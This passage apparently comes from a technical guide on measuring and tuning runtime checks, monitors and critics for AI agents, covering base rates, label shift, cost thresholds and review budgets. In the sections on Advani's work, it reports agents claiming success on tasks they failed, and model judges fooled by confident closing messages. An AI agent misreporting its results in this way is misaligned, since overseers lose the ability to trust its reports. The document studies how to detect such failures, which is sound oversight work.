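The pooled precision of 52% doesn't describe any of the three domains. Telecom accounts for 44% of the false alarms but only 2% of the true alarms, which the bottom row of the table doesn't show.

The pooled figure also changes with the mix of tasks. Telecom makes up 41% of the runs. If it grew to 80%, with airline and retail keeping their relative sizes, the pooled base rate would fall to 2.4% and the pooled precision to 28%, although neither the agent nor the check had changed. Precision can rise in every domain while pooled precision falls. If the developer also cut the false-reject rate from 5% to 4%, precision would rise to about 69% in airline, 70% in retail and 7% in telecom, but pooled precision with the new mix would be 33%, down from the original 52%.

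A developer who knows the rates for each domain can recalculate the pooled figure when the mix of tasks changes by using the log to count the runs in each domain. The developer needs new labels only if the rates within the domains have changed too.

### Correcting for a new base rate

Base rates within a domain change over time, for example when a shop introduces a complicated returns policy and its agent starts making more mistakes. If the check only accepts or rejects, the developer can put the new base rate into the precision formula. In the running example, a rise in the base rate from 1% to 2% would increase precision from 8.8% to 16%.

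Scores need a correction of their own. A score is calibrated if it works as a probability, so that about 30% of the items scored 0.30 are wrong. That probability already includes the base rate of the data used for calibration. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, give the rule for replacing an old base rate π with a new one π′. For two classes, it is

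new odds = old odds × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)]

Suppose a developer calibrates a score on tasks with a 10% base rate of errors, then uses it on tasks with a base rate of 0.4%. The prior odds of an error fall from 1:9 to 1:249, so the odds that any given item is wrong fall by a factor of about 28. A score of 0.30 now corresponds to a 1.5% chance of error, and an item would have to score 0.92 to have a 30% chance.

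The developer may not know the new base rate, but can estimate it from unlabelled data. One method is the Rogan–Gladen formula from the previous section, with the check in place of the judge. If the alarm rate in the running example rises to 11.7%, the formula gives (0.117 − 0.10) / (0.95 − 0.10), or 2%. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, study the same calculation for any number of classes and prove that the estimate approaches the true rate as the data grow, even if the classifier is biased or badly calibrated.

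Rare errors make the estimate much less reliable. Lipton and colleagues' error bound applies only once the labelled set passes a minimum size, which grows as the rarest class shrinks. For a perfect check and a 1% base rate, the minimum is about 13 million labelled items. The bound is a worst-case guarantee, and estimation errors are usually far smaller, but they are still large compared with a base rate of 1% or 2%. In the running example, even if the developer knows the check's error rates exactly, chance variation in 10,000 new steps gives the 2% estimate a margin of about 0.7 percentage points either way.

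Saerens and colleagues propose a method that estimates the new base rate from the scores instead of the verdicts. It starts with the old base rate, rescales every score to it, takes the average of the rescaled scores as the new base rate, and repeats until the estimate stops changing. Suppose a score takes only two values, 0.90 and 0.01, and is calibrated for a base rate of 10%. In a new log, 2.9% of steps score 0.90 and the rest score 0.01, so the average is 3.6%. Rescaling the scores to that base rate and averaging again gives 2.5%. The next two rounds give 2.2% and 2.1%, and the estimate settles at 2%.

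In a test on artificial data, Saerens and colleagues trained a classifier on equal numbers of two classes and applied it to sets with other proportions. When one class made up 10% of the new set, their method estimated 14.7% on average and the method based on verdicts estimated 18.1%. Rescaling the scores with these rough estimates still raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% possible with the true proportions. But 10% was the lowest share tested, and an error of several percentage points would make either method useless for an agent that is wrong 1% of the time.

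All these corrections assume that only the proportions of wrong and correct items have changed. Wrong items must still look like earlier wrong items, and correct items like earlier correct ones. Lipton and colleagues call this label shift. In their example, a pneumonia outbreak increases the number of patients but doesn't change what the disease looks like on an X-ray. Under label shift, the check's sensitivity and false-reject rate stay the same, because sensitivity depends only on the wrong items and the false-reject rate only on the correct ones.

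The correction can make scores less accurate when a different assumption fits better. Suppose a score already accounts for task type and gives telecom runs low values. If telecom runs become more common, each score is still accurate and the average falls without any correction. Rescaling the scores would count the same change twice.

### When the check's error rates change too

Label shift is a reasonable assumption for a disease whose symptoms are the same in every season, but less so for agents, whose errors depend on the model, the task and the wording of the prompt.

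In medicine, a test's error rates can vary with how common the disease is, which doctors call the spectrum effect. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* models it as a test that applies a fixed threshold to a measurement that varies between patients. As the disease becomes rarer, sensitivity falls and specificity rises, by up to 30% over the range studied. Runtime checks might show a similar effect when a better agent makes errors rarer. The remaining errors would be harder to catch, but the check would also flag fewer of the correct steps, so precision might fall less than the formula predicts.

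Task difficulty can also change a check's sensitivity and false-reject rate. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that had attempted the same tasks repeatedly. In one pair of coding tasks, an agent solved the easier one in nine attempts out of ten and the harder one in one attempt out of ten. A check that rejects every attempt at the harder task and accepts every attempt at the easier one would have a sensitivity of 0.90 and a false-reject rate of 10% on a log with equal numbers of attempts at each task. If nine-tenths of the attempts were at the easier task, its sensitivity would be 0.50 and its false-reject rate 1.2%. The agent and the check are the same in both logs, and the check can't distinguish successes from failures within either task because it gives every attempt at that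 task the same verdict.

Real predictors of failure behaved partly like this imaginary check. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues calculated the area under the ROC curve across all tasks, as is usual, and then again by comparing only attempts at the same task by the same model. On 80,036 coding runs, a predictor based only on each task's failure rate scored 0.945 across tasks and exactly 0.5 within them. A predictor that used the first five turns of each run scored 0.686 across tasks but only 0.543 within them. The within-task score rose to 0.653 after 20 turns.

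The group found the same gap with other people's systems. On a different set of coding runs, Dubey's monitor had an area of at most 0.55 across tasks during the first thirty steps. Failures by stronger agents were also harder to predict. Among 17 models, the within-task area was 0.83 for the weakest and below 0.5 for the two strongest. The models differ in other ways, so capability may not be the cause. Still, when a developer upgrades an agent, its errors may become both rarer and harder to catch.

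Kim and colleagues measured how much the error rates of their citation checkers changed on newer papers and over time. They tested the models on 448 references based on papers from 2024 and 2025, most of which were newer than the models' training data. They also repeated the main test of two Claude models in September 2026, four months after the first run, with the same model names, prompt, references and settings. The last column below gives the precision if 2% of references are faulty.

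| Checker | Change | Sensitivity | False-reject rate | Precision at 2% |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.1 | Newer papers | 0.837 → 0.958 | 0.411 → 0.759 | 4.0% → 2.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Newer papers | 0.614 → 0.939 | 0.146 → 0.763 | 7.9% → 2.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Newer papers | 0.476 → 0.626 | 0.050 → 0.250 | 16% → 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Newer papers | 0.752 → 0.716 | 0.072 → 0.073 | 18% → 17% |
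| Claude Opus 4.7 | May → September | 0.752 → 0.906 | 0.072 → 0.154 | 18% → 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | May → September | 0.781 → 0.916 | 0.127 → 0.161 | 11% → 10% |

Most of the models treated unfamiliar papers as invented. Their sensitivity rose because they rejected nearly every reference, including the valid ones. The two Claude models were the exceptions, possibly because they judge unfamiliar papers better or because their training data included these papers.

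Correcting for the base rate would make the estimate less accurate here. If 2% of the newer references were faulty, GPT-5.1 would reject 76% of the whole set. A developer who put that 76% into the formula with the old error rates would conclude that 83% of the references were faulty.

The difference between May and September is harder to explain. Opus became much better at catching faults, but its false-reject rate more than doubled, so its alarms became less reliable. Kim and colleagues had changed nothing and attribute the difference to the service behind the model name. They accessed the models through an intermediary, OpenRouter, so either OpenRouter or Anthropic could have caused it.

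Providers sometimes change what runs behind a model's name. In August 2025, a routing error affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, according to InfoQ (2025). In April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt to make its answers shorter, found that it hurt code quality, and removed it four days later. Several changes that spring affected different groups of users at different times, and Anthropic had trouble distinguishing the complaints from normal variation. Such changes can alter the agent's base rate, or a model judge's error rates, even when the developer has changed nothing.

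A monitor calibrated on one model can fail when a developer replaces that model. Dubey calibrated a statistical monitor on runs by Qwen 2.5 7B and then used it on runs by Llama 3.1 8B, with the same tasks and tools. It rejected 75% of healthy runs, and its area under the curve was 0.527, barely better than guessing. After recalibration on healthy Llama runs, the area was 0.885. The poor result therefore came from the difference between the two models' normal behaviour, not from Llama runs being unusually hard to monitor.

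The way an agent writes can affect a model judge's verdict. Advani tested five judges with five versions of the prompt and found that they took confident closing messages as evidence of success. Giving them the full task specification didn't help. When they had to separate false successes from honest failures, the area under the curve was between 0.18 and 0.30, worse than guessing, because they considered the honest failures more likely to be failures than the false successes. Advani also had a model rewrite the closing messages of honest failures as confident reports of success, which changed the verdict of two of the judges in about a quarter of cases. A new prompt that makes an agent sound more assured could therefore lower a judge's sensitivity without changing the agent's work.

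A check's performance can also differ between domains with similar base rates. False success is about as common in airline tasks as in retail tasks, so correcting for the base rate would make almost no difference when moving from one to the other. But when Advani trained a text classifier on one and tested it on the other, its area under the curve was 0.70, compared with 0.85 on new tasks from domains it had trained on. The classifier had learned words specific to each business.

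### Why the alarm rate is a poor warning signal

A developer can track the alarm rate without labels. Lipton and colleagues prove that under label shift, when the check's error rates are fixed, the alarm rate changes if and only if the base rate does. If the error rates can also change, the same alarm rate can have several causes. The table shows the effects of different changes on 10,000 steps in the running example.

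| Change | True alarms | False alarms | Alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 95 | 990 | 10.9% | 8.8% |
| Base rate doubles to 2% | 190 | 980 | 11.7% | 16% |
| False-reject rate rises to 10.9% | 95 | 1,079 | 11.7% | 8.1% |
| Base rate doubles, false-reject rate falls to 9.13% | 190 | 895 | 10.9% | 18% |
| Sensitivity falls to 0.50 | 50 | 990 | 10.4% | 4.8% |

The alarm rate can rise by the same amount whether the agent starts making twice as many errors or the check becomes slightly stricter with correct steps. The developer would want to fix the agent in the first case and the check in the second. If the false-reject rate falls as the errors double, the alarm rate can stay the same.

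A serious loss of sensitivity also has little effect on the alarm rate, which falls by less than half a percentage point if the check starts missing half of all errors. The alarm rates in two logs of 10,000 steps can differ by about 0.9 points through chance alone, and by more if false alarms cluster in certain runs. Comparing two such logs therefore wouldn't reliably reveal any of the changes in the table.

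A large jump is still worth investigating. Dubey's monitor rejecting three-quarters of healthy runs would be obvious on the first day. But a stable alarm rate is not evidence that nothing has changed, and a small rise doesn't identify the cause. The developer can identify it by labeling a sample of the rejected steps. Out of 200, about 32 will be wrong if the base rate has doubled, and about 16 if the false-reject rate has risen instead. Labeling them takes around 17 hours at five minutes a step.

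### Keeping the estimates current

Developers should estimate error rates separately for each type of task. Estimating the false-reject rate takes few labels, because it is close to the alarm rate when errors are rare, and the alarm rate for each type is already in the log. In the telecom example, the imagined check has an alarm rate of 5.3%, so even if the true base rate were 2.3%, the false-reject rate could not be below 3%.

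Precision and the base rate need more labels. Labelling 200 rejections for each of ten task types would take about 170 hours, and some types may not have that many. Partial pooling helps with small groups by combining each group's own data with the average across groups. A simple version is

estimate = (x + m × p₀) / (n + m)

where x is the number of errors among n labelled items of that type, p₀ is the average rate across types, and m is the number of labels that the average is worth. A group with few labels gets an estimate near the average, and a group with many labels gets one near its own rate.

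The value of m depends on how much the true rates differ between task types. If τ is the standard deviation of those rates, m is roughly p₀(1 − p₀) / τ² − 1. Advani's three domains have an average base rate of 6.9% and a standard deviation of 5.7 points, so m is about 19. Suppose a developer adds a fourth task type, labels 30 random runs and finds no false successes. The raw estimate is zero, although the true rate could be as high as 9.5%. Partial pooling gives 2.7%. If the developer labels 300 runs and still finds none, the pooled estimate falls to 0.4%. If the standard deviation across the three domains were only about one point, m would be about 640 and the pooled estimate after 30 runs would be 6.6%.

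Three domains are too few to measure τ well, so these figures only illustrate the method. Partial pooling can also mislead when a group differs from the others for a known reason. With no errors in 100 labelled telecom runs, the estimate would be 1.1%, three times the rate Advani found, and the predicted precision would be 15% instead of 6%. It would be better to pool telecom only with other tasks in which the customer can see and change the system.

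Developers also need new labels after any change to the agent's model, prompt or tools. If they use a conformal method to limit false alarms, they need to recalibrate it too, because the limit depends on new runs resembling the old ones. If possible, they should change the agent and the check at different times. Otherwise, they can't tell from the labels which of the two caused a change in precision.

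A developer can find out whether the check itself has changed by rerunning it on a saved set of labelled steps. This requires no new labels, and because the steps are the same, any difference in the verdicts comes from the check or from randomness in its answers. Repeating the original run several times shows how large that randomness is. For a model judge that a provider hosts, the test is worth running weekly even if the developer has changed nothing, and a dated version of the model is safer than a name that always points to the latest one. The saved steps don't show how the check treats a new agent's output, so the developer has to label new steps for that.

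When the agent changes, some types of check take more work to update than others. Dubey's monitor takes 1.7 seconds to refit, but the developer first has to collect healthy runs from the new agent. Dubey's rules on totals and required calls needed no adjustment for Llama 3.1 8B. They caught all 110 failed runs and rejected none of the ten good ones, although ten runs are too few to rule out a false-reject rate of 26%.

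Trained classifiers need examples of errors as well. When Advani added 100 false successes and 100 honest failures from the new domain to the training data, the area under the curve for a simple linear classifier rose from 0.69 to 0.83. With the same examples, a more complex classifier fell from 0.66 to 0.54, so a developer should test a retrained check before using it. To find 100 false successes by random sampling, a developer would have to label about 1,000 runs in retail but 27,000 in telecom. For errors that rare, writing a rule that compares the agent's claim with the database is more practical.

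## Choosing a threshold by cost

How many false alarms to accept depends on the check's current error rates, how much harm a false alarm or a missed error does, and what happens after a rejection. In the running example, 8.8% of alarms are real. The check can easily be worth running if a person reads every alarm, but it can do slightly more harm than good if every alarm makes the agent try again on its own.

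### The basic rule

Take a calibrated score that puts the probability of an error in some step at q. Let C_false be the extra cost of rejecting a correct step instead of accepting it, and C_miss the extra cost of accepting a wrong step instead of rejecting it. Rejecting the step then has an expected extra cost of (1 − q) × C_false, and accepting it has one of q × C_miss. Rejecting is cheaper when

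q > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives this rule. The costs don't have to be money, as long as they are all in the same unit.

For example, a wrong refund might cost €50 if it goes through, while a reviewer who always spots it needs five minutes, which costs €2.50. Rejecting a correct refund wastes that €2.50. Rejecting a wrong one also costs €2.50 but saves €50, so C_miss is €47.50. The threshold is 2.50 / 50, or 5%. When reviewers catch every error, the threshold is the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error.

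Elkan warns that people often measure different costs from different starting points. Here, the likely mistake is to count review time for false alarms but not for correct ones. In the refund example, this changes the threshold only from 5% to 4.8%. The mistake matters more when the cost of a review is closer to the cost of an error. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a study of content moderation, sets the cost of a review at about 64% of the cost of an undetected error, so the correct threshold is about 64%, but the mistake would give about 39%.

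The rule also needs accurate probabilities. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) considers an agent that asks a person for help when its estimated chance of being right is too low. If the agent overstates that chance by a fixed amount, the effective threshold moves by the same amount. In the refund example, an agent overconfident by five percentage points would ask for help only when the true probability of error exceeds 10%, twice the right level.

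When scores rank items correctly but are too extreme to read as probabilities, Elkan recommends finding the threshold from data. A developer can label a sample of steps from each band of scores and set the threshold where the share of wrong steps falls to 5%.

### The same rule on the ROC curve

A developer who knows only a check's sensitivity s and false-reject rate f can compare settings by their average cost per step:

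π(1 − s) × C_miss + (1 − π)f × C_false

Two settings cost the same if the line joining them on the ROC plot has a slope of

(1 − π) / π × C_false / C_miss

Provost and Fawcett use this slope to choose a point on the curve in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*. Starting from the bottom left, lowering the threshold is worthwhile as long as the curve is steeper than this slope. In their example, correct items outnumber wrong ones by five to one. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the best point is where the curve's slope is 5. If a miss is 25 times as bad as a false alarm, the best point is much further to the right, where the slope is 1/5.

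For the refunds, with 1% of steps wrong, the required slope is 99 × 2.50 / 47.50, or 5.2. The line from "reject nothing" to the example check has a slope of 0.95 / 0.10 = 9.5, which exceeds the required slope, so the check is worth using. If the base rate halves to 0.5%, the required slope doubles to about 10.5 and the check is no longer worth using, because its precision drops to 4.6%, below the required 5%.

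The 5% threshold stays the same when the base rate changes, but an old score no longer gives the true probability of error. If the developer calibrated the score when 1% of steps were wrong and only 0.1% are wrong now, a step with a true error probability of 5% has an old score of about 35%.

Rough cost estimates are often enough for the developer to decide whether to use a check with a fixed threshold. The example check raises 990 false alarms to catch 95 errors, so it is better than no check if C_miss is more than 10.4 times C_false. It accepts 8,910 correct steps and 5 wrong ones, so reviewing every step is better than using the check only if C_miss is more than 1,782 times C_false. Between those limits, the check is better than either alternative.

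A check with lower precision can be the better choice when missing a fault is much worse than raising a false alarm. Among the citation checkers that Kim and colleagues compared, Gemini 2.5 Pro has the highest precision of the six shown earlier. If 2% of 10,000 references are faulty, it catches 95 faults and raises 490 false alarms, while Claude Opus 4.7 catches 181 and raises 1,509. Opus raises about 12 more false alarms for each extra fault it catches, so it is the better choice of the two if missing a fault is more than 12 times as bad as a false alarm. DeepSeek-V3.2 is never the best choice, however the two errors are weighted, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 catches slightly more faults with less than a quarter of the false alarms.

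### When a rejection can spoil correct work

The basic rule assumes that a rejection fixes a wrong output and leaves a correct one unharmed. But when a check sends an output back to an agent, the agent may repeat its mistake or replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

Let r be the probability that a rejection repairs a wrong output, d the probability that it spoils a correct one, c the cost of handling the rejection, and M the loss if the task ends badly. Accepting the output has an expected cost of qM. Rejecting it costs

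c + q(1 − r)M + (1 − q)dM

The middle term is for wrong outputs that stay wrong, and the last is for correct outputs that become wrong. Rejecting is cheaper when

q > (c + dM) / (M(r + d))

With r at 0.5, d at 0.05 and no handling cost, the break-even probability is 0.05 / 0.55, or 9.1%. The running example's precision of 8.8% is just below that. Acting on its 1,085 alarms would repair about 47 of the 95 wrong steps and spoil about 50 of the 990 correct ones.

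A small d can cancel a much larger r. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) calculates how large r must be for revision to help when a system revises every output without a check. If 75% of outputs start out correct, r must be more than 3 times d, and at 95% it must be more than 19 times d. At the running example's 99%, r must be more than 99 times d. The check lowers this multiple to 10.4 by sending back only the steps it rejects, but r is still too small, at 10 times d.

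Several studies have measured these rates for language models revising their own answers. In *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), a method called RARR corrected 47.1% of the wrong answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, and made 4.5% of its right answers wrong. The break-even, d / (r + d), is therefore 8.7%. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) asked 29 open-weight models to reconsider their answers without any new information. The table shows four of the results, on yes-or-no reading questions and school mathematics, with the break-even for each.

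| Model and task | Wrong at first | Repaired (r) | Spoiled (d) | Break-even | Change in accuracy, points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| OLMo 3.1 32B, reading | 14.2% | 20.7% | 1.4% | 6.4% | +1.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, reading | 10.7% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 13.5% | −1.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 14B, mathematics | 20.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | 8.0% | +6.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 82.6% | 35.0% | 19.1% | 35.3% | +25.5 |

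Llama 3.1 70B repaired errors at a higher rate than OLMo but still lost accuracy, because it spoiled more correct answers and had fewer errors to repair. Llama 3.1 8B spoiled nearly a fifth of its correct answers but still gained 25 points, because it had few correct answers to lose. Even a weak check would have helped the 70B model, since revising only flagged answers would have broken even at a ratio of sensitivity to false-reject rate of about 1.3, if flagged answers had the same r and d as the rest.

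The message that accompanies a rejection also affects d. Reitich asked Llama 3.2 to revise 357 programs that already passed their tests. It broke 28 of them when the prompt contained only the task and its own program, and 100 when the prompt also included material written by another model.

A developer can change the response to an alarm instead of the threshold. The next table compares two responses to the running example's 1,085 alarms, with a loss of €50 per failed task. The automatic retry costs €0.05 and has the r and d used above. The human reviewer costs €2.50, repairs 90% of wrong steps and spoils 0.5% of correct ones. These figures are invented.

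| Response | Break-even | Steps repaired | Steps spoiled | Handling cost | Net result |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Automatic retry | 9.3% | 47 | 50 | €54 | about −€150 |
| Human review | 6.1% | 86 | 5 | €2,713 | about +€1,300 |

The retry is 50 times cheaper and still loses money.

Higher stakes alone don't rescue the retry. If handling costs nothing, M cancels out of the formula, because a more valuable task is also a more valuable task to spoil. The calculation changes only if a spoiled task does less damage than an undetected error. For instance, the confused agent might hand the customer over to a person. If that costs L instead of M, the rule becomes

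q > (c + dL) / (rM + dL)

With M at €50 and L at €5, the break-even for a free retry falls from 9.1% to 1.0%, and the example check is clearly worth enforcing. A developer can therefore gain a lot by making sure that when the check disrupts a run, the run ends in a reported failure.

### An accurate critic that made agents worse

In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a check that predicts failure well interrupts agents. Their check, which they call a critic, is a small language model with 0.6 billion parameters, trained on 7,636 steps from earlier runs. On tasks it had not trained on, its area under the ROC curve was 0.94.

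When the critic's predicted probability of failure exceeded 0.6, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or left the action in place and added a warning that the agent might be about to fail. It could intervene up to three times in a run. Vasudev and colleagues tried both responses with raw and with recalibrated scores, for a total of four versions.

They tested three agents on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts; GAIA, a set of tasks for a general assistant; and ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores. The last column gives the lowest and highest success rates among the four versions.

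| Benchmark | Agent | Success without critic | Success with critic |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 49.7–54.7% |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 66.7–70.3% |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 34.7–38.5% |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 8.9–14.5% |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3–31.1% |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 12.2–16.7% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 6.9–8.6% |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 13.4–15.8% |
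| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 15.3–16.6% |

On HotPotQA, even the best version lowered MiniMax's score by about 26 points. No version helped any agent on the first two benchmarks. On ALFWorld, where the agents failed at least five times in six, the best version raised Qwen's success rate by 2.8 points. That gain is less certain than the losses, because its one-sided p-value of 0.014 rises to 0.056 after a simple correction for picking the best of four versions.

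On HotPotQA, all the observed harm came from interruptions in the first two steps, when the agent already had the right answer. One question asked which star of *Roseanne* appears in the film *Scream 2*. Qwen had the answer at once, but the critic interrupted and Qwen began searching. The search triggered further interruptions until Qwen ran out of steps without answering.

Changing the critic's threshold didn't solve the problem. For Qwen on HotPotQA, with recalibrated scores and the undo response, the results were as follows.

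| Threshold | Success rate |
|---:|---:|
| 0.4 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 43% |
| 0.6 | 51% |
| 0.7 | 54% |
| 0.8 | 52% |
| 0.9 | 48% |
| No critic | 57% |

The benchmark has only 100 questions, so the differences between thresholds are mostly noise, and 0.7 may not be the best. But all six thresholds did worse than no critic. A developer who left the last row out of the sweep would have enforced the critic at 0.7. Random interruptions at the critic's usual rate gave 49%, barely below the 51% for the critic at 0.6.

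Vasudev and colleagues' results suggest that false alarms matter more than their conclusion implies. They conclude that the main limit is how well agents absorb corrections, rather than how well the critic predicts failure. But they also estimate that if the critic interrupted only the HotPotQA runs that were going to fail, Qwen would gain 7.7 points, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax 4.0. For MiniMax, removing the false alarms would turn a loss of about 26 points into a small gain.

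An area under the curve of 0.94 doesn't guarantee few false alarms over a whole run. In one set of 100 HotPotQA tasks, Qwen failed 42 without the critic. The critic interrupted 78 of the tasks at least three times each, including at least 36 that Qwen had solved without it.

The benchmarks also score no answer the same as a wrong one. MiniMax gave no answer to 3.3% of HotPotQA questions without the critic and to 46.1% with it, so its wrong answers fell from about 33% of questions to between 15% and 19%. If a wrong answer were more than roughly three times as bad as no answer, the critic would have reduced the total harm despite the fall in success.

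These results may not hold for other kinds of check. Versions of the critic with 14 billion parameters did no better, which Vasudev and colleagues attribute to a lack of varied training data. They didn't test a leading model as the critic. Their warning also gave no reason for the alarm, whereas Dubey's agents repaired many of their failures when told which check had failed. More detail doesn't always help, though. When the agent's own model wrote an explanation of each alarm, Qwen's success rate rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, but MiniMax's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%.

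### Whole-task rates and per-alarm rates

Vasudev and colleagues also give a condition for deciding whether to use a critic at all. Let p be the share of tasks that fail without the critic, R the share of those failures that become successes with it, and D the share of successes that become failures. The critic raises the success rate if

p > D / (R + D)

In the 100 tasks just mentioned, the critic fixed 7 of the 42 failures and turned 11 of the 58 successes into failures. R is therefore 17%, D is 19%, and the break-even failure rate is 53%. The actual failure rate was below that, at 42%, and using the critic resulted in four fewer successes.

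This has the same form as the earlier formula with c set to zero, but R and D cover all tasks, including those the critic never interrupted, while the earlier r and d apply only after a rejection. R and D therefore already reflect how often the critic raises alarms. If a check inspects each item once, R = s × r and D = f × d.

For the running example, R is 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475 and D is 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005. The break-even base rate is therefore 1.04%, and the actual base rate of 1% falls just short of it. The per-alarm rule gives the same result, since the precision of 8.8% is just below the break-even precision of 9.1%. Mixing the two rules is misleading. Comparing the precision with the break-even base rate makes the check look far better than it is, while comparing the base rate with the break-even precision makes it look far worse.

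A high failure rate alone doesn't make intervening worthwhile. Qwen failed 81% of the GAIA tasks, and the critic still made its results worse. In another test, Qwen wrote software patches in a single attempt and failed 90% of the time. Undoing the attempt and trying again didn't help, because the second attempt had no new information and R was close to zero.

### What a 50-task pilot can establish

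Vasudev and colleagues recommend estimating p, R and D with a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks, running each one with and without the critic. Before the full ALFWorld test, they ran 50 tasks with Qwen. The agent failed about 89% of the time, R was about 12% and D about 56%. The failure rate was above the break-even of about 82%, so the pilot predicted a gain, and the full test also showed one.

The estimate of D is based on very few runs. The published figures are consistent with 50 tasks run three times each, with 16 successes in 150 runs, and the critic spoiled 9 of those successes. The 95% interval for 9 out of 16 is 33% to 77%. That interval is too narrow, because the 16 successes could come from as few as six tasks.

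The estimate of R is also uncertain. The figures are consistent with 16 rescued runs out of 134 failures, which gives an interval of 7% to 19%. At the low end of that range, with D still at 56%, the break-even is about 88%, almost the same as the failure rate. The critic rescued 16 runs and spoiled 9, and if it had no effect on average, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance nearly a quarter of the time.

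Random variation between runs can also look like an effect of the critic. Vasudev and colleagues calculated that choosing the better of two runs would raise Qwen's HotPotQA score from 57% to 68%. This implies that two runs end differently on as many as 22 tasks in 100, with about 11 changing in each direction. A critic that only restarted the run could therefore appear to turn 11 successes into failures and 11 failures into successes per 100 tasks. The break-even would then equal the agent's own failure rate. A developer can measure this effect by running the agent twice without the critic, much as Canale and Soulis restarted runs with the original action.

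Before-and-after totals can't replace paired runs because they show only the net change. Reitich re-examines an older experiment in which GPT-4 reviewed its own answers to 200 mathematics problems and went from 191 correct to 183. That result could mean it spoiled 8 correct answers and repaired none of the nine wrong ones, spoiled 17 and repaired all nine, or anything in between.

If an agent fails on only 1% of tasks, a 50-task pilot will probably contain no failures, so it can't measure R. But R can't exceed 1, so the check can only help if D is below about 1%. Three spoiled tasks out of 50 would be enough to reject the check, since the lower end of the interval for D is 2%. Even with no spoiled tasks, the pilot couldn't justify approving the check, because D could still be as high as 5.8%. Showing that D is below 1% takes about 300 successful tasks with none spoiled.

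### Working within a review budget

When people review the alarms, they often have to decide how many to read. Advani's text classifier for false successes shows why average precision is a poor guide. The first three rows below convert the classifier's three published settings to counts per 1,000 runs, and the last row is for reviewing everything.

| Runs flagged | False successes found | Average precision | Precision of the added flags |
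|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 | 36 | 72% | 72% |
| 100 | 50 | 50% | 28% |
| 200 | 62 | 31% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 70 | 7% | 1% |

Flagging 200 runs instead of 100 lowers the average precision from 50% to 31%, but the precision among the second hundred is only 12%. The average is higher because it includes the first hundred, which the reviewers would read anyway.

Suppose a review costs €2.50 and catching a false success saves €15. A flag is then worth reviewing if it has at least a 17% chance of being real. Reviewing 100 runs makes a profit of €500. The next 100 reviews cost €250 and save only €180, so reviewing all 200 lowers the profit to €430, even though the average precision across the 200 is 31%, well above 17%.

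The 12% figure is an average across the added flags. The best of them are probably real errors more often than that and the worst less often, so the ideal cut-off may lie between the two settings. The figure is also uncertain, and the true value could be anywhere from 7% to 20%, because the width of Advani's intervals suggests a test set of roughly 900 runs, in which about 11 of the 90 added flags were real errors.

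The precisions that Advani's table gives for the best model judge and the classifier are not directly comparable, because the published figures imply that about 44% of the judge's test runs were false successes, against 7% of the classifier's. When each flags 20% of runs, the judge's precision is 55% and the classifier's is 31%. At a 7% base rate, the judge's precision would be around 10%. The judge also finds only a quarter of the false successes, while the classifier finds 89%.

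Sometimes the number of reviewers is fixed. If they can read 100 of every 1,000 runs, the developer sets the threshold to flag that many. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026), which decides when to send a shopping query to a more expensive model, describes the effect of such a limit as a shadow price, a charge per unit of budget set just high enough that demand matches supply. For reviews, the shadow price is what one more review would be worth. If the budget covered only 50 runs, the next 50 reviews would save €210 and cost €125, so the developer should pay for more review time.

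The flags most likely to be real aren't always the best ones to read first. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that priority should also depend on whether a reviewer can act on the error, how much harm it would cause and how long the review takes. If the reviewer can fix either error, checking a 40% chance of a €10 mistake is worth €4 on average, while checking a 5% chance of a wrong €400 refund is worth €20. In the paper's own test, ranking by likelihood and ranking by review value nearly tied on one measure when reviewers could read 20% of outputs. Ranking by review value did better on another measure, but that advantage depended on the benchmark's assumptions about which kinds of error a reviewer can act on.

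### When the costs are uncertain

Developers rarely know exactly how much harm an error does, but a rough range is often enough. For Advani's classifier, they can use the precision of the added flags to work out the range over which each setting is best.

| Value of catching one error, in reviews | Best of the available settings |
|---|---|
| Below 1.4 | Review nothing |
| 1.4 to 3.6 | Flag 5% of runs |
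| 3.6 to 8.3 | Flag 10% |
| 8.3 to 100 | Flag 20% |
| Above 100 | Review everything |

If a review costs €2.50 and catching an error saves between €25 and €200, each error caught is worth the cost of 10 to 80 reviews. The best threshold is the same across that range, so there is no need to estimate the savings more precisely.

If the saving could be anywhere from €10 to €100, the best setting could be to flag either 10% or 20% of runs. Flagging 20% loses €130 per 1,000 runs compared with flagging 10% if the saving is €10, but flagging 10% loses €950 compared with flagging 20% if the saving is €100. The developer should therefore flag 20% unless the low figure is much more likely. If €10 and €100 are the only two possibilities, €10 would need a probability above about 88% to justify flagging 10%.

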